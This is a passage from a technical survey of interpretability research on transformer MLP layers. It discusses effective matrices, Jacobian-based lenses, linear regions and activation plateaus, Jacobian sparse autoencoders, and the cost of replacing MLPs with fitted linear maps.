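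The secondary singular vectors can decode to words that are in neither the prompt nor the prediction. In the later layers of Qwen 3 14B, which continues the same prompt with "only", they include "highway", "exit" and "coast". For "Will break", Llama's second vector decoded to words such as "confidentiality" and "promises", while Qwen's gave "ties", "neck" and "dance". Only 14 of the 100 phrases fit Golden's interpretation that Llama's vectors tend toward abstract meanings and Qwen's toward direct ones. A clearer difference is that Qwen's secondary vectors contained related words in Chinese and other languages for 38 of the phrases.

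Even these vectors are specific to one input and one factorization. In each SwiGLU layer, one could instead freeze the up values and the sigmoid inside SiLU, leaving the linear factor of the gate branch as the variable. This would reconstruct the output equally well with different matrices, but the secondary vectors could change. It would be useful to know which decoded concepts would remain.

### Layers and single MLP blocks

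The same method gives a matrix from the embeddings to any intermediate point. In the early layers of Llama 3.2 3B, the singular vectors decode to nothing intelligible. The word "only" first appears in the top vector at layer 19 of 28. The stable rank falls steadily with depth. Golden also computed matrices for the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks before the model adds them to the residual stream. Their stable rank also falls with depth, except for a slight rise at layer 3.

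Some of this decline could come from multiplying many matrices. A matrix that doubles one coordinate and leaves another unchanged has a stable rank of 1.25. The product of five copies has singular values of 32 and 1, so its stable rank is about 1.001. A low stable rank for the cumulative matrix from the embeddings to an MLP's output therefore doesn't show that the MLP's own A(x) has a low stable rank. When Golden treated each layer as a separate matrix, the dimensionality had a large peak near the end of the model, where the cumulative matrices have their lowest stable rank.

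Golden also used the matrices to steer a model's output. In one experiment, Golden computed the matrix that maps the embeddings of "The Golden Gate" to a middle layer's activations, applied it to the embeddings of a new prompt, and mixed the result into the new prompt's activations at that layer. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Golden takes this pilot result as evidence that the matrix captures meaning.

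A simpler explanation is that the matrix is dominated by one component σuvᵀ, so its output is close to a multiple of u for any input. Applying it to a new prompt would then amount to adding a vector in the direction u, as ordinary steering does. The experiment suggests that u represents the bridge, but showing that the rest of the matrix helps would require a comparison with adding u directly.

### Input and output weights in the true Jacobian

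Oh and colleagues studied the ordinary Jacobian of single MLP blocks, which includes the change in the gates, and averaged it over many inputs. For a plain MLP, the Jacobian is a sum with one term per hidden unit. Each term combines the unit's output weights v_j with a vector u_j, the direction in the residual stream that increases the unit's activation fastest. The vector u_j accounts for normalization and the activation function's slope.

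An MLP reads from and writes to the same residual stream, so u_j and v_j live in the same space and have a dot product. The unit amplifies what it responds to if the dot product is positive and reduces it if the dot product is negative, in which case Oh and colleagues call the unit opposed. The sum of these dot products is the trace of the Jacobian, the sum of its diagonal entries. In the toy layer with SiLU at (2, 1), ignoring normalization, the three units contribute about 1.09, 0.93 and 1.86, so all three amplify. Reversing the sign of the third unit's output weights would make it opposed and change its contribution to −1.86.

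Their re-pairing test checks whether training has matched output weights to input directions. It keeps both sets of vectors fixed, randomly reassigns which output weights go with which input direction, and measures how close the Jacobian is to symmetric for each assignment. Symmetry is a suitable measure because the matrix v_j u_jᵀ is symmetric exactly when v_j and u_j lie along the same line, pointing in the same or opposite directions.

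In every trained model, the real pairing of units' read and write directions gave a more symmetric Jacobian than any of 999 random pairings. Before training, the real pairing did not stand out from the random ones. In the middle layers, only about a third of the symmetry came from units' own pairs of directions. The rest came from pairs of different units in which each reads the direction the other writes to, a relationship we would miss if we looked at the rank-one terms individually.

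In the 405-million-parameter GELU model, 83.2% of units across three training runs were opposed. Among the 16 most strongly coupled units in each layer, 98.5% were opposed, and most of the exceptions were in the last layers. Therefore, when the residual stream moves in some direction, the resulting change in a typical middle-layer MLP's output partly cancels the movement.

The opposition appears within the first few percent of training, while the coupling is still weak. The coupling then grows without changing sign. Models trained on web pages, stories, news or books all developed the opposition, but models trained on the same web tokens in random order did not. Shuffling does not change how often each token appears, so token frequencies alone cannot be the cause.

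However, a different pairing can work equally well. When Oh and colleagues shuffled the output weights during training, most of the resulting increase in loss disappeared before the output weights had moved halfway to their final positions. When they shuffled the weights earlier in training, the loss returned to normal even though the new output weights never fully matched the original ones.

For plain MLPs, these findings largely hold for A(x) too. A GELU gate is practically never negative, so the sign of a unit's contribution to the trace of A(x) is the sign of w_j · v_j, which depends only on the weights. Oh and colleagues found that this sign matched the sign from the full Jacobian for 96% to 99% of units in their small and medium GELU models. The main result can therefore be found from the weights alone, without computing a matrix for each input.

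Oh and colleagues also traced the effects of single units. For about seven units in ten, the output opposed the input direction and reached the MLPs of later layers, but hardly changed the next-token prediction. Only about one unit in twelve moved the logits by more than a quarter of the gap between the two highest logits. Methods that interpret output weights by translating them directly into tokens may therefore suit only a small minority of units. Why training favours units whose output opposes their input direction is still unknown.

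### Strengthening and weakening units in gated models

A gated unit has two rows of input weights, gate and up, which makes the signs of their dot products with the output weights harder to interpret. Reversing the signs of both the up weights and the output weights leaves the layer's function unchanged, because the two changes cancel. But it flips the sign of the dot product between the gate and output weights, so that sign can't be interpreted by itself. The dot product between the up and output weights stays the same, because both vectors are reversed.

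The unit's term in A(x) also contains the gate, and a SiLU gate can be negative, so even this second dot product doesn't determine whether the unit amplifies or opposes its input. Oh and colleagues warn that a gate that is closed most of the time is slightly negative on average, so the sign from the weights can disagree with the sign from the Jacobian. They therefore put their results for plain MLPs first, and the 83.2% figure may not hold for SwiGLU models.

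*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) directly compares the input and output weights of neurons in gated models. An "enrichment" neuron writes in much the same direction as it reads, strengthening something already in the residual stream, while a "depletion" neuron writes in the opposite direction. Other neurons have outputs roughly perpendicular to their inputs. One of these promotes the word "there" when the residual stream suggests that a place expression is coming.

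Enrichment neurons were the easiest to interpret, since their input and output correspond to the same concept. One responds to "well" and similar tokens and promotes those same tokens. Depletion neurons are more puzzling, because they promote tokens that seem to conflict with the model's current prediction. In another neuron, the gate and up weights both respond to the absence of "these" in the residual stream. An effective matrix with frozen gates would show only one of the two weight vectors as an input direction and would reduce the other's response to a number.

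Gerstner and colleagues (2026) make a similar division in *Weakening Neurons*, between strengthening and weakening units. According to Oh and colleagues, Gerstner's group compares the weights of each gated unit with mismatched pairs to find similarities larger than chance would produce, and removes the arbitrary sign of the gate. In their subtitle, Gerstner and colleagues attribute "outsize influence" to the weakening units. This fits the finding that the strongest pairs in GELU models are nearly all opposed, though the two studies measure different things.

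### The Jacobian lens

All the matrices so far describe either one input or one block. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) instead averages Jacobians of most of the network over many prompts. The resulting Jacobian lens translates a vector in a middle layer into tokens. An older method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding directly to that vector. This works poorly in early layers because the model has not yet put the information into the form that the unembedding decodes.

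The Jacobian lens first multiplies a layer's vector by a matrix, the average derivative of the final-layer vectors with respect to the vector at that layer. The average covers many prompts and positions, and it includes effects on later positions as well as the current one. The lens uses the same matrix for every input at that layer. The product indicates which tokens the vector tends to make more likely across contexts.

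In a single ReLU layer, the Jacobian at every input is a sum of the same rank-one matrices, one per hidden unit, each with a coefficient of 1 when its unit is on and 0 when it is off. Averaging the Jacobians replaces each coefficient with the fraction of inputs for which the unit is on. A unit that is active for 7% of inputs gets a coefficient of 0.07, and the average doesn't show which inputs those were or which other units were active at the same time.

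Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, give a reason why such an average can still be useful. If the inputs follow a normal distribution, the average Jacobian equals the matrix of the best linear fit, the one that minimizes mean squared error. For example, a single ReLU with a standard normal input has an average slope of ½, and the best-fitting line has the same slope. The two can differ for other distributions. If the ReLU's input is −1, 1 or 3 with equal probability, the average slope is 2/3 but the best-fitting line has a slope of 3/4.

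The activations of real transformers are far from normally distributed, because a few can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. For this reason, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object to the explanation in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*. Yan and colleagues account for the departure from normality with a separate error term. In Qwen3 8B, both this error and the error from fitting a curved function with a linear one shrink towards the final layer, which would explain why the Jacobian lens works badly in early layers.

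Ostrow and colleagues instead study which directions remain after averaging. They show that the strength of a direction in the averaged matrix is the product of three quantities: the average size of its effect, how consistent the effect is across later positions, and how consistent it is across contexts. Suppose the Jacobian is diagonal with entries 2 and 3 in one context and 2 and −3 in another. The second direction is stronger in both contexts, but the average has entries 2 and 0, so only the first remains. An instruction such as "today is opposite day" could reverse effects in this way.

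The lens thus favours information with a lasting, stable effect, such as the topic of a document, over information whose meaning depends on context. Ostrow and colleagues also found that the singular values of individual and average Jacobians could be very different in four open models, so the average need not resemble any of the matrices that went into it. The average's strongest directions also need not explain much of the variation in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues had found that the directions their lens identified accounted for only a small part of it.

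The average also weights parts of the text unequally. Yan and colleagues found that a small fraction of position pairs accounts for most of the total squared size of the Jacobians. Many of these pairs link a position to itself or to one nearby, while others involve a few positions that influence, or are influenced by, many others. Building the lens from only the 10% to 20% of positions with the largest Jacobians made it significantly better at recovering the correct intermediate concepts, so the remaining positions had mostly added noise.

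## How far a local description extends

An effective matrix or a Jacobian describes a layer at one input. To find out how far from that input the description holds, researchers move an activation away from its original value and observe which gates switch and how the output changes. In 2022, Black and colleagues used such experiments to ask whether the boundaries between linear regions also separate meanings. They called this approach the polytope lens.

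### The polytope lens

Interpretability researchers often assume that a network represents each concept as a direction in its activation space, with the length along that direction giving the concept's strength. Black and colleagues objected that this ignores the nonlinearity. Doubling a hidden vector doubles everything downstream in a fully linear network, but with activation functions and biases it can also switch later units on or off, which changes the direction of the vectors in later layers. When they scaled up the hidden activations for an image of a cougar, the classifier's prediction changed to cheetah. The effect is less direct in a transformer because normalization removes the length of the residual vector before each block, but scaling the vector still changes the relative size of what later blocks add to it.

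Networks also seem to represent more concepts than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The concepts' directions then overlap, and each active concept produces a little interference along the others. A ReLU unit can remove this interference if it stays below the unit's threshold, so what a direction means depends partly on where the thresholds are. Black and colleagues therefore proposed a group of neighbouring linear regions as the basic unit of meaning. Regions with similar activation patterns usually have similar matrices, since the matrices differ in only a few rank-one terms.

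They predicted that a direction with several meanings would pass through several regions that each have one meaning. They also predicted that boundaries would be denser between categories than within them, and that a direction would keep its meaning until the activation crossed a zone with many boundaries.

To test the first prediction, Black and colleagues recorded which hidden units were on in GPT-2 Small and grouped tokens whose patterns differed in only a few units. Many groups had a recognizable theme. One in an early layer contained "http" and "https", and one in a later layer contained terms for groups of patients in medical trials. The on/off pattern evidently retains much of the meaning even without the sizes of the activations. But clustering the raw activations also gave groups with a single meaning, and so did most of the directions that a standard factorization method found in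 layer 4. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer regions to directions.

They tested the second prediction on InceptionV1, an image classifier. For each pair of images, they counted the units that were on for one and off for the other, then divided that number by the distance between the two images' activations. This density was lower for images of the same class than for images of different classes. The difference was small, but highly significant with this much data (p ≈ 4 × 10^−46). It was larger in layers closer to the output and absent in an untrained network.

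The third prediction was only partly right. When Black and colleagues scaled an activation down, it crossed a dense shell of boundaries about halfway to the origin. But when they scaled it up, the predicted class often changed where there were few boundaries. The shell seems to mark the lower end of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning, but nothing similar marks the upper end. They wrote that they were not sure the approach's benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

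The matrix for one activation pattern may apply to only a few inputs, because a network can use a large number of patterns. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) ran 220,738 inputs through a two-layer ReLU transformer with at most 256 working hidden units per MLP. The first MLP had 67,313 distinct activation patterns, an average of about 3.3 inputs per pattern, and the second had 145,834, an average of about 1.5. Explaining the matrix for every pattern in the second MLP would therefore mean explaining about two-thirds as many matrices as explaining one for every input.

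### Stable regions

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for larger regions by watching the output instead of the gates. They took the residual vectors A and B that two prompts produce at the last position after a model's first layer. Then they reran the first prompt with A replaced by

A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α between 0 and 1, and measured how far the final residual vector moved.

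In one pair, the first prompt was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the second ended in "in" instead of "very". As α increased in Qwen2-0.5B, the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. Janiak and colleagues call the flat stretches stable regions. For a more similar pair, whose prompts ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. They took this to mean that both prompts lie in one region. However, they plotted each curve relative to its own total change, so a straight curve doesn't show that the change was small.

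They then interpolated between 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts in Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was steeper in larger models and became steeper with training. Randomly initialized models had nearly straight curves.

Along the path between two dissimilar prompts, the output of Qwen2-0.5B typically crossed one sharp boundary, but hundreds or thousands of the 4,864 gates in its last layer changed sign from one end to the other. This suggests that single activation patterns are too fine a unit for describing the model's behavior. If a model behaves much the same on both sides of most gate changes, describing each pattern separately records many differences that hardly matter.

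Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is indirect. They did not measure the size or number of the stable regions. They counted the gates that differed between the two ends of each path, in one layer of their smallest model. This count misses any gate that switched and then switched back, and they call it a weak lower bound on the number of boundaries crossed.

The count also doesn't show where along the path the gates switched. The last layer comes after nearly all the processing that produces the jump, so many of its gates may have switched at the jump. To show that one stable region contains many activation patterns, we would need to count the gate changes between two points on the same flat stretch. Also, Qwen2's gates are smooth, so a change of sign does not mark the edge of a linear region.

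It is also uncertain how closely stable regions correspond to meaning. The pairs of texts with the gentlest curves consistently ended in the same token, even when the rest of the text was unrelated, while the pairs with the steepest curves ended in different tokens. Soon after the first layer, the boundaries may therefore reflect differences in the final token as much as differences in meaning. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

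### Which blocks make the boundaries

In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced the flat stretches, or plateaus, to the MLP blocks of GPT-2 Large. When they repeated the interpolation with every MLP output held at its average along the path, the plateaus disappeared. Holding the attention outputs at their averages had little effect. A version of the model without LayerNorm gave almost the same curves as the original, so the plateaus do not seem to require normalization either.

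They also found that the size of each MLP's Jacobian rose sharply along the path at the boundary between plateaus, so a Jacobian computed at either prompt would greatly underestimate the change in between. To measure the density of gate changes, they counted the hidden units whose GELU output changed sign at each step and divided by how far the MLP's input had moved. This density had a moderate peak at the same boundary in most layers, and no peak for a pair of prompts without plateaus.

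This result is closer to the second prediction of the polytope lens than anything Black and colleagues measured in a language model. A single gate change may matter little, but gate changes are more concentrated where the output changes quickly. The experiments cover one model and focus on a few example prompts, so we don't know how general the peak is.

*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) defines regions without using gates. It fits between 1,000 and 32,000 overlapping Gaussian clusters to 100 million residual vectors from Llama 3.1 8B, and does the same for Gemma 2 2B. Each cluster has a centre and ten directions along which its members vary. Some clusters are narrow, such as one for the token "National", and others cover a broad topic such as films. In most settings, moving an activation towards a cluster's centre steered the models better than using sparse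 autoencoder features.

These clusters are few enough to study and have practical uses, but they only describe where activations lie, so a layer need not apply similar matrices throughout a cluster. Ma and Wolfinger instead define regions from the unembedding, objecting that such clusters are empirical and have no exact geometric structure.

### Sparse autoencoders

Interpolating between two prompts changes many things at once. To change one concept at a time, we need a way to split an activation into concepts, and the most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, which computes

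s = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec s + b_dec

The vector s has many more coordinates than x, but TopK keeps only the k largest and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights to make the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible. Each coordinate of s is called a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction it adds to x̂. Other versions use ReLU instead of TopK and add a penalty on large values of s to keep most features at zero.

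For example, suppose x has 1,024 coordinates, s has 65,536 and k is 32. The autoencoder approximates each activation as a constant plus a weighted sum of 32 directions chosen from a list of 65,536. Because so few features are active at once, researchers can often work out what a feature represents by reading the passages that activate it most.

However, *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) concludes that a real activation is more than an unstructured collection of features. Artificial activations built out of features had less pronounced plateaus around them than real ones did.

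### Jacobian sparse autoencoders

An ordinary sparse autoencoder shows which features are present before and after an MLP, but not how the MLP computes one set from the other. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one autoencoder on an MLP's input and another on its output. Decoding the input features, applying the MLP and encoding the result gives a function from input features to output features. For active features, entry (i, j) of its Jacobian is

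e_iᵀ W_out S(x̂) W_in d_j

Here d_j is the direction that input feature j adds, e_i is the row of encoder weights for output feature i, and S(x̂) is the diagonal matrix of the activation function's slopes at the reconstructed input. The entry is therefore the MLP's Jacobian measured from one feature direction to another.

Training the pair of autoencoders penalizes the absolute values of the Jacobian's entries as well as the reconstruction errors, so each output feature tends to depend on only a few input features. With 65,536 features on each side, the full Jacobian has about 4.3 billion entries for every token. But only 32 features are active on each side for any token, so at most 1,024 entries are nonzero, and training a pair takes only about twice as long as training one ordinary autoencoder.

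With a suitable penalty, the Jacobian had far fewer large entries. The reconstructions were only slightly worse, and the features scored about as well on automated interpretability tests. The Jacobians were also sparser in trained transformers than in ones with random weights, so the sparsity partly reflects what the models learned.

In Pythia-410m, one strongly connected pair of features responds to the start of negative contractions, such as "didn" before "'t". The Jacobian entry for this pair reaches about 0.4, so reducing the input feature by 1 should reduce the output feature by about 0.4.

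That prediction is reliable only if the slope stays the same over the whole change. Farnik and colleagues tested this by varying one input feature across its usual range while keeping the others fixed. Of 10,000 relations between an input and an output feature, 88% were straight lines, 10% were zero on one side of a threshold and a straight line on the other, and 2% had some other shape. In a larger test on one layer of Pythia-410m, they subtracted 1 from input features whose median value was 2.5. For 97.7% of 10 million pairs, the Jacobian almost exactly predicted the size of the change in the output feature.

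In most of the failures, the Jacobian entry was close to zero but the output feature changed a lot because the subtraction had crossed a threshold. Any discontinuous jump in the output must come from TopK, which sets a feature to zero as soon as it falls out of the top 32. The MLP cannot cause such a jump because a GELU layer is continuous.

### Why so many gate changes can leave a straight line

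An output can change almost linearly with a feature even when many gates switch. Suppose the output has a slope of 1 as one feature grows, and 1,000 ReLU units switch along the way, each changing the slope by 0.001. If every change is an increase, the slope rises gradually from 1 to 2, and the output looks like a smooth curve. If increases and decreases alternate, the slope stays within 0.001 of 1. If the signs are random, the final slope is typically within a few hundredths of 1. The activation pattern changes 1,000 times in all three cases, but the matrix computed at the starting point would predict the output poorly only in the first.

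However, the constant slope is the Jacobian's, and in a GELU layer the effective matrix generally predicts a different change. Farnik and colleagues' results support using the Jacobian over a fairly wide range but do not show that frozen gates would work equally well.

The 97.7% figure depends partly on the many pairs of features with hardly any connection, because correctly predicting almost no change counts as a success. The training penalty pushes most Jacobian entries towards zero, and the median pair in that layer had an average absolute entry of only 0.0007. The penalty also makes the relations more linear. Farnik and colleagues found a noticeably higher share of straight lines with it than with ordinary autoencoders.

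Changing one feature at a time cannot reveal how features interact. For example, the product s₁s₂ is linear in each variable when the other is fixed. At (3, 2) it equals 6, and the slopes give the exact drop when only one variable falls by 1, which is 2 for s₁ and 3 for s₂. If both fall by 1, the drop predicted from the slopes is 5, but the actual drop is 4. Interactions like this could be common in gated MLPs, which multiply two projections of the input. Farnik and colleagues tested only Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, which use GELU layers without gating.

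In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) used another test of whether the sparser Jacobians correspond to simpler computation. They ranked the connections between input and output features by importance, removed the less important ones in stages, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In a four-layer toy model with 216,000 parameters, Jacobian autoencoders did 8.5% better overall than ordinary TopK ones, though they did worse in the first and last layers. Fillingham and colleagues could not train them effectively across a whole transformer block. The penalty seems to make the connections through an MLP somewhat simpler, but by less than the drop in the number of large Jacobian entries might suggest.

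### One MLP and the whole network

Farnik and colleagues found nearly straight lines when they changed one of 32 active features and measured the output of a single MLP. Janiak and colleagues found sharp jumps when they replaced the whole activation vector and let the rest of the network process it. The two results are compatible because the second experiment moves the activation further and passes it through more layers.

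Small departures from a straight line can become large when layers repeat them. Take the function

f(t) = 3t² − 2t³

for t between 0 and 1. It never differs from t by more than 0.1, and its steepest slope is 1.5, so a single application looks fairly linear. It moves 0.45 only to about 0.43. But after ten applications, 0.45 ends up within a billionth of 0 and 0.55 within a billionth of 1, and the slope at the midpoint is about 58. Real layers do not all apply the same function, but Shinkle and Heimersheim saw a similar build-up in GPT-2 Large. Each layer flattened the plateaus a little and made the boundary steeper, and the effect grew with the number of layers between the interpolation and the measurement.

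Later layers can also undo a change before it reaches the output. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) added a vector to the residual stream and found that its effect along that direction decayed exponentially over the following layers. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that adjacent layers systematically counteract each other's contributions in five of the seven open models it studied. This fits Oh and colleagues' finding that most hidden units in their GELU models write against the direction they read. An accurate matrix for one MLP may therefore be a poor guide to how a change affects the model's prediction.

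The direction of a change matters as well as its size. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated residual vectors at an early layer and recorded how large a rotation it took to break the plateau. They did this in six models, including Gemma-2-9B, so plateaus do occur in at least one Gemma model. They compared directions that stand for a concept, such as gender or wealth, with mixtures of two such directions. If a and b are the amounts of each direction in a mixture that just breaks the plateau, and a₀ and b₀ are the amounts needed when each acts alone, they fitted

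(a/a₀)^p + (b/b₀)^p = 1

When p = 2, this curve is an ellipse, as it would be if the rest of the network applied one fixed matrix to the change and the two directions had perpendicular effects. A larger p means the network is more sensitive to the pure directions than to their mixtures. In Gemma-2-9B, p averaged 2.42 for concept directions and 2.28 for sparse autoencoder features, compared with 2.03 for random directions. As Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim turned the concept directions towards random ones, p fell steadily to 2.

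The difference is consistent but modest. At p = 2.42, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs to be only about 6% larger than either direction alone to break the plateau. A fixed matrix could also give p > 2 for a particular pair if the two effects partly cancelled, so the evidence comes from the pattern across hundreds of pairs.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim take their results to suggest that models suppress interference between overlapping features, much as the argument for the polytope lens assumed. They also mention that the network may instead push any unusual activation back towards typical ones, whatever features it contains. In preliminary experiments, searching for directions with a high p did not reliably find features.

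## Replacing an MLP with one fixed matrix

Farnik and colleagues found that an MLP's output is often nearly linear in one feature at a time, but the same matrix might not work for entirely different inputs. To test this, researchers can replace a trained MLP with one matrix and one constant vector, used for every token, and measure how much worse the model predicts text. If the effective matrix and effective bias hardly varied over real inputs, the model would predict text almost as well as before.

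The researchers first run text through the model and record the MLP's input x_i and output y_i at many tokens. Ridge regression then finds the matrix W and the constant b that minimize

Σ ‖W x_i + b − y_i‖² + λ‖W‖²

The sum runs over the recorded tokens, and ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W. The λ term keeps these entries from becoming huge when the inputs barely vary in some directions.

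The usual measure of harm is perplexity. If p_i is the probability that the model gave to the i-th correct token, then

perplexity = exp[−(log p₁ + … + log p_N)/N]

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens. A 1% rise in perplexity corresponds to a rise of about 0.01 in the average loss.

### What the regression finds

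The fitted matrix generally differs from the average of A(x). For normally distributed inputs, it is the average Jacobian, which the Jacobian lens also uses. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives the formula for single MLPs. In a plain MLP, each unit's coefficient is its average slope instead of its average gate. For a GELU unit whose linear value has mean −1 and standard deviation 1, the average gate is 0.24 and the average slope is 0.13.

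For ReLU the two averages agree, but the fitted matrix still generally differs from A(x) at every input. The fit can still be fairly good when gates switch often. If z is standard normal, the gate is off half the time, yet the line 0.5z + 0.4 explains 73% of the variance of ReLU(z). For a unit that is on for only 7% of normally distributed inputs, the best line explains about 21%. Trained models have sparse activations, which should make a fixed matrix less accurate.

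### Costs in GPT-2 and Pythia

Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, replaced one MLP at a time with a fixed matrix in six models, all with plain GELU layers. Balogh fitted each matrix on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text with λ = 0.01 and measured perplexity on separate text.

| Model | Layers tested | Cheapest layer | Most expensive layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23 of 24 | layer 8, +1.6% | layer 23, +12.3% |
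| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | layer 5, +0.38% | layer 31, +3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | layer 5, +8.6% | layer 2, +117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | layer 12, +3.1% | layer 6, +28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | layer 6, +7.4% | layer 2, +31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 of 32 | layer 10, +1.9% | layer 0, +513% |

Balogh writes that every model has middle layers where replacing the MLP with a fixed matrix degrades performance by less than 4%, but the measurements don't support this for Pythia-160M or Pythia-1B. The claim fits GPT-2 much better. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing the MLP in any one of layers 2 to 15 degrades performance by between 1.6% and 2.5%.

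Balogh suspects that the difference between the two families comes from their architecture. In GPT-2 the MLP receives the residual stream after attention has added to it, while in Pythia the MLP and attention receive the same vector in parallel. The families also encode word positions differently. But they were trained on different data too, and no experiment in the study separates these explanations.

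### Reconstruction error and loss

The perplexity cost alone doesn't show how well the matrix imitates the layer. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, measured both for every MLP in three 12-layer models, one of which, llama-160m, uses SwiGLU. The measure of fit is R², the share of the output's variance that the best affine map explains on held-out text. A few of the results, along with a check on the larger SwiGLU model TinyLlama-1.1B, show how loosely the two measures are related:

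| Model and layer | R² | Rise in perplexity (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 0 | 0.79 | 2.6 |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 1 | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| Pythia-160m, layer 0 | 0.92 | 52 |
| Pythia-160m, layer 1 | 0.45 | 63 |
| llama-160m, layer 0 | 0.96 | 76 |
| llama-160m, layer 3 | 0.98 | 40 |
| llama-160m, layer 10 | 0.56 | 8.8 |
| TinyLlama, two layers | 0.04–0.07 | 2.9–5.1 |

In llama-160m, the matrix for layer 0 explains 96% of the variance, yet substituting it for the MLP nearly triples perplexity from about 41. In TinyLlama, the matrices explain almost none of the variance, but substituting them raises perplexity by only 15% to 26%. The rise in perplexity is therefore poor evidence of whether a layer is linear.

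R² gives the most weight to the output directions with the most variance. Suppose one output coordinate has a variance of 100 and another a variance of 1. A fit that predicts the first perfectly and the second not at all has an R² of 0.99, but later layers may depend on the second. Something similar happens in layer 2 of GPT-2 Small, where the overall R² is 0.996 but the median R² across individual output coordinates is 0.16. A rank-one matrix is enough to reach at least 90% of that overall R². Layer 0 of Pythia-160m is closer to linear across its output coordinates, with a median R² of 0.89.

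Early layers can also be fragile for reasons unrelated to their gates. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) removed whole layers, including attention, from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B and found that the first few were exceptionally critical. The +513% for layer 0 of Pythia-2.8B may therefore partly reflect how much the rest of the network depends on that layer.

The fitting procedure also affects how linear a layer appears. On a GPT-2 layer where the exact solution reaches an R² of 0.95, Whipp found that gradient descent had reached only about 0.25 after 3,000 steps. A few very large activations slow the training, so stopping early makes the layer look far more nonlinear than it is. Studies also differ on how much the replacement raises perplexity. For layer 0 of Pythia-160m, Balogh measured a rise of 16.9%, or about 8 points, while Whipp measured 52 points.

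A linear fit that minimizes squared error does not necessarily minimize the model's loss. *ReplaceMe* (2025) replaced groups of whole transformer blocks with fitted linear transformations. A least-squares fit gave a perplexity of 20.23, while a fit based on the angle between vectors gave 15.88. Both had an average benchmark accuracy of 0.63, about 90% of the original model's performance.

In language models, the matrix's error seems hard to describe with a simple function. Whipp added a small bilinear term to the best affine map, but this raised R² by less than 0.01 in most layers. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) fitted polynomials of up to degree seven to the remaining error in GPT-2 Small. On the tokens with the largest errors, the polynomials explained at most 6% of the variance in layer 9 and 26% in layer 11. By contrast, Belrose and Rigg used quadratic functions to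 explain over 95% of the variance of a small image classifier's output, so results from simple networks may not carry over to language models.

### When the layer adds little

The residual stream bypasses the MLP, so most of the information reaches the next layer whatever replaces the MLP. *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2024) reported that a linear map could predict one layer's residual vectors from the previous layer's with a score of about 0.99 out of 1. But the score fell considerably when the residual stream was removed and the map predicted only what the layer had added. If a layer adds a vector one tenth as long as its input, copying the input leaves an error of about 1% of the squared length, even if the added vector is unpredictable.

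Balogh replaced only the MLP's own output, so copying the residual stream doesn't make the matrix look more accurate. Perplexity can still make it look more accurate than it is, because errors in a small output have little effect on the model's predictions. Later layers may also correct some of the error, much as Patrawala and colleagues found adjacent layers counteracting each other.

A fixed matrix should therefore have to raise perplexity less than deleting the layer does. Balogh's first study doesn't make this comparison, but the second deleted the last MLP of GPT-2 Small, which raised perplexity by 16.9% overall and by 10.1% to 43.3% for different groups of tokens. Replacing the last MLP of GPT-2 Medium with a matrix had raised perplexity by 12.3%. If deletion raises perplexity about as much in GPT-2 Medium as in GPT-2 Small, the matrix recovers only about a quarter of what the MLP contributes.

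Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher (2025), in *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization*, compared deletion with least-squares replacement in models that use SwiGLU. They replaced attention layers or whole transformer blocks, not MLPs alone. These are average benchmark scores for Llama-3.1-8B, which scores 70.2 when intact:

| What they changed | Deleted | Replaced with fitted matrices |
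|---|---|---|
| 8 attention layers | 69.8 | 69.8 |
| 4 whole blocks | 64.3 | 67.2 |
| 8 whole blocks | 40.2 | 59.3 |
| 12 whole blocks | 43.9 | 50.4 |

Deleting eight attention layers works just as well as replacing them with matrices. For whole blocks, replacement clearly works better than deletion, though the two methods also use different rules to choose which blocks to change. Replacing eight of the model's 32 blocks with matrices still lowers its score by 11 points.

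### Several layers at once

When Balogh replaced layers 10 to 13 of GPT-2 Medium together, perplexity rose by 17.9%. Replacing any one of them alone raised it by at most 2.5%, so the combined increase would have been at most 10.4% if the separate effects multiplied. Replacing twelve middle layers raised perplexity by 246%, compared with at most 34% under the same assumption. These experiments used different text samples from the single-layer tests, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A matrix fitted to the intact model's activations receives different inputs once earlier layers have been replaced, and errors from those layers feed into later ones.

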